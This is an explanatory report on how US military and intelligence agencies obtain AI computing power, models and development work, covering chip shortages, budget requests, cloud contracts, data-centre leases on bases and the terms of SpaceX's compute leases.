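# Commercial AI computing power and development contracts for the US military and intelligence services

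## What is bought and who buys it

The US military and intelligence services get most of their artificial intelligence from private companies. They pay for software, engineers' labour and the use of machines, and they are shortest of machines. The industry calls these machines "compute", a term that covers specialised chips and the buildings, electricity, cooling and networks needed to run them. A government that wants more compute than it owns can rent it from companies with large data centres or build its own, and it can pay AI developers to build and adapt systems to run on either. One company may sell several of these things, and a single AI system usually depends on several contracts at once, so news reports often wrongly treat them all as one kind of deal.

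### From the analyst's question to the power supply

The National Security Agency (NSA) supplies policymakers and military forces with foreign signals intelligence, which is drawn from communications and other electronic signals. Suppose an NSA analyst has several million intercepted messages in a dozen languages and wants the few that discuss a certain shipment. The analyst does not know what words the speakers used, so a keyword search will miss most of the relevant messages, but a large language model can search by meaning.

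AI is particularly valuable to the spy agencies for finding intercepts that people overlooked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make some tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models this way erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

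The analyst types a question into an application connected to the message store. Typically, the application checks which messages the analyst is allowed to see, retrieves those likely to be relevant, and passes them to the model with the question. The agency can write this application itself or buy it from a software company.

The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally owns it and licenses its use. The model runs on a cloud service, which consists of the software and staff that find a free machine, load the model onto it, store the data and keep other customers out. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon Web Services.

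The next layer is chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The cloud company usually buys them, though a government can buy its own. The data centre that houses them may belong to the cloud company, a landlord or the government. Intercepted messages have to be handled in a separate building or room officially approved for secret material. The bottom layer is power, from a utility or the site's own plant. The lower layers constrain the upper ones more than a software buyer might expect. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the chip that the agencies were short of in 2026, needs liquid cooling and far more electricity than older data centres can supply, so an agency can't simply install it in an existing classified site.

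### Training, inference and GPUs

Answering the analyst's question is an example of inference, in which a trained model produces an output from new input. During training, which comes first, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this until the gains no longer justify the cost. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The graphics processing unit (GPU), first made for drawing images on screens, suits this work because it performs thousands of simple calculations at once.

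Training and inference use GPUs differently. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its day, ties up many thousands of connected GPUs for weeks or months, and the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips. Inference needs far fewer GPUs for a single question, but it needs them again for every question from every user. Models also now use more computation for each answer. The "reasoning" models of 2024 demonstrated that more computing during inference gives better results, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. An agency that never trains a model can therefore still need a great many GPUs.

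Adapting a model falls between the two. Engineers may train a finished model a little further on the customer's documents, which takes much less computing than the original training. Or they may leave the parameters unchanged and give the model instructions, software tools and access to a database.

### Four kinds of purchase

These deals can be sorted well enough by who supplies the model, who operates the machines, and what the buyer pays for, although there is no official classification.

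| Purchase | Who supplies the model | Who operates the machines | What the buyer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | The buyer | The supplier keeps the hardware powered, cooled and in repair; the buyer runs its own software on it | A block of capacity for a fixed period |
| Cloud service | The buyer, or a developer whose model the buyer chooses | The cloud company, which also runs the software that manages the machines | Machine time, storage and tools, by use or by advance commitment |
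| Access to a finished model | The developer | The developer, a cloud company or the buyer | User licences, or the amount of text the model processes |
| Development work | The developer, which adapts it | Whichever party the contract names | Engineers' work and the prototypes they deliver |

SpaceX seems to have been offering raw compute in July 2026. Reuters' *Musk’s SpaceX in talks to provide computing power to the Pentagon* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, described talks about access to data-centre capacity, worth billions of dollars, on which the Defense Department would run AI models. It reported only talks and did not specify whose models the department would run. If they were SpaceX's own, the deal would cover more than raw compute.

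A planned venture between CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos is closer to a cloud service. It would offer US intelligence and defence agencies a classified cloud for training and running models, with tools for analysing images and combining intelligence from different sources. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), CoreWeave would provide its platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure system design, cyber operations and fitting the system to each agency's work. The companies had not signed definitive agreements when they announced the plan in July 2026. This kind of service differs from raw compute in degree. When the supplier runs more of the software, the buyer needs fewer specialists but has more work to do if it later switches supplier.

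The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the remaining two purchases in July 2025 (CDAO 2025). It awarded development contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose engineers had to build new "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting between them. Separately, the office was giving staff access to finished models for general use, through the department's existing data platforms and through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage and requires only a login.

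Real systems combine these purchases. When a developer's model runs on another company's government cloud, which is the most likely arrangement for the NSA analyst, the customer buys access to the finished model from the developer and a cloud service from the host. Each purchase has its own terms and can fail separately. In May 2026, the NSA could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The classified cloud lacked the Grace Blackwell chips that those versions require, and buying the chips would not have been enough, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not extend to the NSA.

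Anthropic's Mythos model, by contrast, could run on the previous generation of chips, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a classified contract for the NSA's continued use of Anthropic's products was close to completion. But a month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits. Such restrictions block the use of a model without ending the cloud contract.

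The government can also host a developer's model itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, ran OpenAI's o3 on its own Venado supercomputer for national security research. By the three questions, this is access to a finished model, with no cloud company involved. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cited the case to congressional leaders as a reason to fund more dedicated government compute. OpenAI has an interest in that funding, since more government machines would mean more places to run its models. The example shows that the owner of the model and the owner of the machines need no commercial tie beyond a licence.

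### The buyers, and two systems they use

The largest buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Within it, the CDAO signed the 2025 development contracts and ran the department-wide AI programmes. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), though the new name marks no technical advance. The office's head said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The armed services also make their own purchases, as the Army did with its language-model workspace.

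The NSA is formally part of the Defense Department but does not always buy as part of it. While the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a threat to its supply chain, the White House chief of staff authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is outside the department. A deal reported as the Pentagon's may therefore not involve either agency. Both agencies work on classified cloud networks, and the chip shortage affected both.

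Palantir, a data-analysis software company, built the Maven Smart System, an application that can use language models from other companies. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, supports battlefield awareness and command, and helps military personnel choose targets. The Pentagon has not explained precisely how AI contributed to finding targets in Iran or elsewhere. Its leaders have directed that Maven become a program of record, an established program with its own continuing place in the budget. The SIO is responsible for Maven, but in November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was directing it.

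GenAI.mil is a portal through which staff chat with commercial models. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 and intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, but that figure doesn't show how many use it. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for sensitive information but not for classified information, so the analyst with the intercepted messages could not use the portal for that search. The ChatGPT version supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be included, but the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on its use.

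### The sellers

The frontier developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, which make the most capable general models. The hyperscalers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, the largest general cloud companies. Neoclouds are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the best known of those covered here, had more than 1 gigawatt of power in active use in early 2026. It drew much of its business from a few very large customers, and government work would make it less dependent on them.

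Defence integrators such as Leidos know how to get a system approved and working inside an agency, and they employ people with security clearances. They don't make frontier models or chips. Leidos has more than 50,000 employees and took in about $17.2 billion in 2025. The Next Web reckons that clearance, rather than chips, limits the classified cloud that Leidos and CoreWeave are planning, which would explain why CoreWeave, which already has plenty of computing power, wants to work with Leidos.

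Some sellers belong to more than one type. Google is both a developer and a hyperscaler. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, also became an AI developer when it acquired xAI, effective 2 February 2026. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had founded xAI separately in 2023. xAI had taken over the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired X as well. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. Scientific American gave the reported value of the combined business as $1.25 trillion. It said the stated motive was to put data centres in orbit, because those on Earth need immense amounts of power and cooling. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

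In the meantime, SpaceX acquired data centres on the ground along with the Grok models. Colossus is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II is a group of data centres in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX puts their combined computing power at about 1 gigawatt, and says it opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days by reusing the shell of a factory. It trains Grok there and also rents capacity to others, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok; Willison (2026) quoted the passage of the filing that describes both uses. SpaceX therefore develops frontier models and also rents out chips, much like a neocloud. It was a major military supplier before it did either, and launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions of 2025. It could sell the Pentagon a model, the machines to run it on, or both.

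### Reading the sums of money

The dollar figures attached to these deals are at least as easy to confuse as the deals themselves. A request is the amount the executive branch asks Congress for. An appropriation is a law in which Congress allows spending up to a given sum for a given purpose. An obligation arises when an agency signs a contract or places an order that legally commits it to pay, though the cash may leave the Treasury months or years later. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under one contract, but the agency does not have to spend that much.

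The headline figure of $9 billion for spy-agency chips was still only a request in May 2026. The White House had approved it, but Congress had not yet voted on it, so none of the money was available to spend. The administration was also reprogramming $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had already appropriated from one use to another. Of the two sums, only the $800 million could buy computing capacity soon.

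By coincidence, $800 million is also the combined ceiling of the four development contracts of 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The CDAO could have paid the four companies only a small fraction of that. Announcements between companies are even weaker evidence of spending. In its filing on the Leidos venture, CoreWeave says deployment depends on "federal appropriation priorities", meaning money that Congress may not provide.

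## The government's shortage of computing power and its plan to build its own

The shortage of Grace Blackwell chips that kept the newest versions of ChatGPT from the NSA also limited what the CIA and other agencies could use on classified networks, US officials told The New York Times in May 2026. Staff could not test the new versions either, so an agency had no good way to learn how the models would handle its material before paying for them. The report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, attributed the problem partly to past budgets in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough for buildings that could house such chips.

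Grace Blackwell combines Nvidia's general-purpose Grace processor with its Blackwell GPUs. A common installation links 72 of the GPUs in one cabinet to work as a single machine. That cabinet draws roughly 120 kilowatts, about ten times what the designers of older data centres allowed for, and fans can't remove that much heat. The officials did not explain why the newest ChatGPT versions need this hardware. Memory is a likely reason, because a very large model has to be spread across many GPUs, and the slower links between GPUs on older machines would make each answer slow and expensive.

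Staff could take some problems to unclassified networks, which use the public internet and shared commercial data centres. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Even a question with no classified document attached can reveal what an agency is looking for.

Part of the $9 billion request is meant to create more places to run these chips. Experts expected the agencies to need more money later, beyond that sum and the $800 million being reprogrammed. More funding would not end the shortage quickly, because Amazon Web Services and the other companies that run classified clouds would first have to build suitable data centres, separate from their commercial ones. (Amazon's $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud, announced in 2025, is company investment, not federal spending.) Nvidia tends to release a new chip every year, so a data centre that takes two or three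 years to fund and build may open when developers are already designing models for later hardware.

### What Congress has done with the $9 billion request

Congress has moved towards spending more on AI for the spy agencies, but the public record does not show whether it has approved the $9 billion. On 20 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. The committee said the bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. The unclassified text gives no further details of that funding, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). An authorisation act sets policy and approves amounts, but a separate appropriation has to supply the money.

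The Senate's version is no more revealing. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the amounts only in a classified schedule. The committee's summaries of the bill's eleven AI provisions, which cover matters such as labelling AI output used in lethal targeting, do not mention buying chips. The only public total is the administration's $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program, which the Director of National Intelligence disclosed in April, before the $9 billion became public. It is unclear whether the request includes the $9 billion. If it does, the chips and their buildings would account for about 11 per cent of the request.

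Members of Congress with access to the secret figures also have trouble tracking the money. According to Federal News Network, the House bill contains a complaint that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding is missing from the budget justifications agencies send to the committees.

### What the computing power is for

Searching intercepts, the example in the previous section, is only one source of demand for computing power. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that the US and Israel used Palantir's AI platforms in the Iran war to combine data from different sources and produce targeting information, and that they struck thousands of targets in the opening days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in March that the dispute with Anthropic had made him ask what would happen if such software failed during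 the next fight.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who heads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, thinks a shortfall in storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic". According to Ma's summary, he argues that long-range weapons, aircraft, satellites, missile defences and drones all depend on moving and processing data faster than an enemy can. He also wants computing power to train AI on the intelligence, logistics and targeting data that those forces collect. Deptula was writing to defend data centres against public opposition, and he argues that demand is growing but does not estimate its size. Ordinary office work on the GenAI.mil portal adds to that demand.

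Counts of targets or eligible staff do not tell a planner how many chips to buy. For that, the planner needs to know how many people use a model, how often they use it and how much text it produces each time. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model also writes tokens that the user may never see, as it works towards an answer. The basic calculation is:

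GPUs needed = (users × requests per user per day × tokens per request × peak factor) ÷ (seconds in the working day × tokens per second per GPU)

The table shows it applied to two imaginary cases. In one, a million people use a chatbot for routine work. In the other, 100,000 people give tasks to agents, which plan, search, check their results and try again.

| Quantity | Chatbot | Agents | Basis |
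|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Requests per user per day | 20 | 20 | Assumption |
| Tokens written per request | 1,800 | 180,000 | Assumption |
| Tokens per day | 36 billion | 360 billion | Calculated |
| Average tokens per second | 1 million | 10 million | Calculated for an assumed ten-hour day |
| Tokens per second at the busiest time | 2 million | 20 million | Assumes a peak of twice the average |
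| GPUs needed | 2,000 | 20,000 | Assumes 1,000 tokens per second from each GPU |

The second group has a tenth as many users but needs ten times as many chips. The number of tokens per request therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest to forecast because it depends on models that developers have not yet released. The speed of each GPU is nearly as uncertain. It varies with the size of the model and how long users will wait, and if it were 100 tokens per second instead of 1,000, both chip estimates would be ten times as large. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to read the input, which is less per token than for writing but can be substantial when an agent reads whole archives.

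Some of the demand comes from automated processing rather than analysts' questions. If an agency had a model write a 1,000-token assessment of each of 100 million intercepted messages a day, the work would occupy about 1,160 GPUs around the clock at the same assumed speed. Secrecy raises the total further because agencies keep unclassified, secret and top-secret networks apart. Idle chips on one network can't take the overflow from another, so each network needs enough chips for its own busiest hour.

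### The AI Arsenal request

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Pentagon proposed to own much more of its AI computing equipment. The initiative, called "AI Arsenal", would cost $29.5 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department wants to stop paying for "scattered clusters" of GPUs in different organisations and to plan its computing as a single portfolio. An official said the resulting "government-owned AI infrastructure" would maximise the government's buying power and support AI across the federal government as well as the military.

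The Pentagon wants to use the money to build hardened data centres at several sites and, at the same time, buy the first GPUs and AI supercomputers for them. Each data centre would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), meaning that it has official approval to handle the most sensitive intelligence. Buying the hardware during construction saves time if the work goes to plan. If a building runs late, the government will own expensive chips with nowhere to put them, and they will lose value as newer ones come out.

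The requested $29.5 billion would buy about 295,000 GPUs, assuming each cost $100,000 with its share of the building, power supply and network. That is nearly 150 times the number in the table's chatbot case and about 15 times the number in its agent case. Secure construction would raise the cost per chip. The comparison is too rough to show that the request is too large, but it suggests that the Pentagon is planning for much more than staff asking a chatbot to draft memos. Training, automatic processing of sensor data and very heavy use of agents could all take up capacity on that scale.

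Other reports of the same budget give different totals. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* cites a $4.2 billion line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in the P-1, the budget document that lists what the Pentagon wants to buy. "Sovereign" means the government would own and control the equipment instead of relying on commercial clouds. The line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The P-1 does not break the sum down or name the organisation that would spend it.

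*Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*, an article from the Indonesian news site VOI, gives a third figure, $46 billion. VOI adds the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, requested through the Office of the Secretary of Defense, to two requests from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. DISA requested $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance and $4.2 billion for procurement.

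VOI's account is third-hand, from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti through Sputnik and the Indonesian agency Antara. But its largest component matches DefenseScoop's figure, and its smallest matches the P-1 line in amount and type of spending. Most likely, the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure is in addition to AI Arsenal and is DISA's share of the equipment: modular data centres, electrical systems for racks, cabling and encryption devices. The two together come to $33.7 billion, and the $46 billion total also includes the $12.3 billion for DISA's operations.

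The boundaries between the projects are less clear. VOI describes the $29.5 billion as money for chips and supercomputers, but the budget text quoted by DefenseScoop also covers building data centres. VOI says DISA's operations money pays for hardening, cooling and SCIF security, which seems to be work on the same kind of building. DISA may be upgrading existing sites while AI Arsenal pays for new ones, but neither account confirms this. The spy agencies' $9 billion may overlap with these requests, so it can't reliably be added to the $46 billion.

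### A plan that depends on a reconciliation bill

Congress normally pays for the military through annual appropriations, which usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Reconciliation is a procedure that allows certain tax and spending bills to pass with a simple majority. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution instructing committees to write the bill. Budget officials call the money in such a bill "mandatory" because it becomes available without an annual appropriation. They call annually appropriated money "discretionary".

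The Pentagon's $1.45 trillion budget proposal assumed $350 billion of mandatory money from a reconciliation bill that Congress had not passed. All of the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure was part of that mandatory money, so the Pentagon has no smaller discretionary request to fall back on if the bill fails. DefenseScoop also describes the money for AI Arsenal as mandatory.

The bill's prospects were poor from early on. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators were casting doubt on another defence reconciliation bill. The administration was also relying on that bill to fund shipbuilding, munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield. Because the appropriators control the ordinary budget, they were also the people best placed to offer the AI programmes other funding.

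On 24 June, Congress received an emergency request for $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion would go to defence, largely because of the Iran war. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no dedicated money in it for the AI software that President Trump had ordered agencies to adopt. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges the company's commercial interest. He writes that the military pays for most command software from its operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs, and that the war had already drained those accounts. An AI data centre could therefore open with users who cannot afford the software they need.

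Three of the four main House and Senate defence committees had marked up the 2027 proposal by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). Senate appropriators unveiled a $1.1 trillion bill in November, after the fiscal year had begun. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, giving priority to Golden Dome, drones and munitions. It does not report whether any of that money is for AI Arsenal. Funding AI Arsenal and the sovereign line in full would take $33.7 billion, almost half of the $69 billion. That is hard to reconcile with those priorities, so the Senate plan probably leaves out most of the AI money, though it may include some.

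That leaves about $281 billion of the original request waiting for a reconciliation bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". He thought any smaller bill would have to replace the money that operations in Venezuela and Iran had taken from the defence budget. Any bill must also pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or it will lapse.

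As of late November 2026, the Pentagon's request for AI Arsenal had no visible source of funding. Congress could still fund part of it through the ordinary budget, or the Pentagon could ask again for fiscal 2028. Until one of those happens, renting is the quicker way to get large amounts of capacity, regardless of which option costs less in the long run.

### Private data centres on military land

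The armed services have also been offering land on their bases to companies that want to build data centres. Federal law lets a military department lease out land that it wants to keep but is not using, under what the Army calls an enhanced use lease. These projects are separate from AI Arsenal. The companies pay for and own the data centres, so construction can go ahead without the appropriations that AI Arsenal lacks.

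In October 2025, the Air Force offered to lease land for AI data centres at five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the centres will mainly serve commercial customers and that the service is "neither requiring nor guaranteeing" its own use of them. An Air Force organisation that wanted capacity would have to negotiate a separate agreement. Mesch (2025), in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*, likewise reported that the leases were for commercial development, though the Air Force might buy services from the centres.

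The Air Force would receive rent, in cash or in kind. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force also wants first claim on its electricity when the grid fails, though it would negotiate separately for any power it took. It wants projects that will reach at least 100 megawatts. Where it can, it will move the base fence so that the data centre is outside the secured area and the developer's workers need not pass through military security every day. The Air Force has since offered 12 more parcels on three bases in Alaska, where the developer would again be responsible for everything from financing to long-term operation, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reports.

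The Army followed in early 2026, offering land at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The solicitation, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers*, makes the lessee responsible for designing, financing, building, owning, operating and dismantling the data centre. According to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, the leases would run for 50 years, and the rent, in cash or in kind, would be at least the land's fair market rental value.

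In March the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre company CyrusOne for data-centre projects on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and about 1,201 acres at Dugway, respectively. The companies won exclusive negotiations with the Army but had not signed leases. In *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), Bloomberg Government expected each project to involve billions of dollars of private investment. In the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), officials projected that Fort Bliss would begin operating in fiscal 2027 and Dugway in fiscal 2029.

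It is harder to tell whether the Army would get any of the computing power. Its officials said the projects would "enhance computational capability for the warfighter". *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) went further, describing the arrangement as land in exchange for access to computing power. Rent in kind might make this possible, but the published terms describe the data centres as commercial and set a minimum value for the rent without reserving a number of chips for the Army. Until the Army signs a lease that reserves capacity, Nieberg's description is best read as the Army's aim.

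The Army's later offers focused more on electricity. In June it invited companies to build power plants on its land, which the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) presents as a way to secure independent power for its bases. On 19 November it offered land at nine bases for power plants and data centres together. The list again includes Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, along with Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Sierra Army Depot in California and Tooele Army Depot in Utah.

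A company may propose a power plant alone, but the Army will reject a data centre without one. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. If the grid failed, the plant would have to restore electricity to the base within an hour and maintain it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules require most bases to be able to run independently for three months, so the 14-day minimum would meet only part of that requirement. Proposals are due on 18 January 2027, so no company had won a lease on any of this land by early December.

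The November offer comes closer than the earlier ones to requesting data centres the military could use for secret work. The Army's first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses built to the government's construction standard for top-secret facilities, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its second is for very large AI data centres in which cooling and other overheads add no more than 15 per cent to the power the computers use. A top-secret campus would have few possible customers besides government agencies and their contractors. But the solicitation text quoted in Wilkins's *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the data centres commercial, and the company would own the building. To use it, an agency would have to pay for capacity under a separate contract, and the building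 would first need accreditation. The Army would not get the data centre when the lease ended, because the company has to restore the land to its earlier condition.

### The dispute in Congress

Lawmakers worried about water, electricity and the lack of information have objected to the leases. By late June the House defence spending bill included a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military installations, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). In July John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed amendments to the House version of the annual defence policy bill. According to *'It's just not right'* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises a Politico report, lawmakers sought one provision requiring the Pentagon to brief Congress on the effects on nearby communities before construction starts and another requiring annual public reports.

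Garamendi called AI data centres "extraordinary consumers of both energy and water" and questioned whether they belong on bases. Mike Levin, another California Democrat, said he was more concerned that neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nor the Pentagon had properly briefed Congress. The advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on data centres on public land shortly before the Army's November offer. Cook cites an August University of Pennsylvania poll in which about three in five US adults opposed new data centres in their area.

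Raw Story's article includes no Pentagon response to the amendments. The services justify the leases on the grounds that AI is a strategic asset, that taxpayers bear no upfront cost and that the land would otherwise earn nothing. The Air Force also requires bidders to show how they would protect local power and water supplies, and it promises an environmental review before it signs a lease. In its November offer, the Army told bidders to avoid drawing on aquifers and to make their water use neutral or better overall.

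Those conditions do not cover every local cost. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that a site on federal land could be exempt from local taxes, or complicate them, while still needing more local infrastructure. He said that rent paid in kind could make this worse. The two provisions that Raw Story describes would reveal such costs but would not stop a project. A briefing due before construction could also come after the Army had signed a decades-long lease. Lawmakers can usually cut the budget of a military programme they dislike, but that threat is weaker when private investors are paying for the buildings.

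## How renting computing power works and what it costs

US agencies have rented commercial computing power for more than a decade, mostly through cloud contracts under which they pay for the machines they use. AI companies that need very large numbers of chips often sign a compute lease instead, which reserves data-centre capacity for a fixed period. SpaceX's leases are a useful example because the company had to disclose their main terms to investors before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. The known customers for these leases are AI companies, but in July SpaceX was reportedly discussing a similar deal with the Pentagon.

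### Cloud contracts

In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon Web Services a ten-year contract worth up to $600 million, called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S). Amazon built a separate cloud for the intelligence agencies, which paid for storage and computing time as they used them. Amazon was the only seller under C2S, but in 2020 the CIA added Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), which lets Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for the agencies' work.

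The Pentagon first chose Microsoft as the sole supplier under a contract worth up to $10 billion, then cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022 it replaced that contract with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), through which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services. The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion, which is separate from the spy agencies' $9 billion request for chips.

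C2E and JWCC each set which companies may sell computing and on what general terms. Signing them bought little computing in itself. An agency buys it through a task order, a smaller contract for a particular need. Suppose an Air Force unit wants to run an image-recognition model on secret data. It describes the work, the security level and the amount of use it expects. The approved companies can compete for the order, and the winner opens an account for the unit. If an engineer then runs eight GPUs for ten hours, the unit is billed for 80 GPU-hours. It pays nothing for GPUs on days when none are switched on.

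Paying by use suits uneven demand, because the cloud company carries the cost of idle machines and recovers it through a higher hourly price. But the unit can only use chips that the cloud company has already installed on the right network. In May 2026 the classified clouds had no Grace Blackwell chips to offer the NSA, so the agency could not have obtained any by placing a task order.

In 2025 Pentagon officials were planning a successor, JWCC Next, which they hoped to open to more suppliers. It had apparently not replaced JWCC by July 2026, when eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) still described JWCC as the programme through which the four companies serve the department. SpaceX is not one of the four, so it would need a place on the successor, a partnership with an approved seller or a contract of its own.

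### The terms of a compute lease

Under a lease, the customer pays for the whole block of chips whether or not it uses them. In return, the provider reserves those chips for the customer, even when demand is high.

The parties first agree on how much hardware the lease covers and what kind. Google's lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, together with ordinary processors, memory and related parts, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). A chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power, since one generation of GPU can do several times the work of another. The lease held by Reflection AI, which develops open-source models, is more specific about the hardware. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that it covers GB300 chips (an upgraded version of Grace Blackwell) and other equipment inside Colossus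 II.

Location and networking also matter, as SpaceX found with its first data centre. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that engineers encountered data delays when they tried to link the original Colossus to two campuses more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chips made the problem worse. During training, all the GPUs must finish each step before any can start the next, so the slowest chips and links hold up the rest. A site that works poorly for one company's training can still be useful to another company for inference.

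SpaceX's prospectus instead describes the leases as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". Both accounts could be true, since engineers who can't use a site for training will leave much of it idle. A government customer would still want to know why the capacity was available and to test its own models there before signing.

The contract also sets a start date, usually with a ramp, a period in which the supplier delivers chips in batches and charges less. Anthropic's ramp covered May and June 2026. Google's ran through September, with the full fee due from October. The newsletter capefearadvisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, points out that Google could end the contract, or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, if SpaceX had not delivered the full number by 30 September and a further month had passed. In a later instalment, capefearadvisors argues that SpaceX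 had probably not installed those chips when it signed, since a company with 110,000 working GPUs to spare would have charged full price at once. That seems right, so part of what Google bought in June was a promise to build capacity. A government customer could easily end up in the same position.

Once the chips are running, the customer pays a flat monthly fee, which the supplier normally uses to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs. The customer copies its model onto the machines, installs the software that spreads users' requests across them, and decides who may use the model. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models, content and data. This arrangement is close to the raw compute described in the first section, although SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" in its filings.

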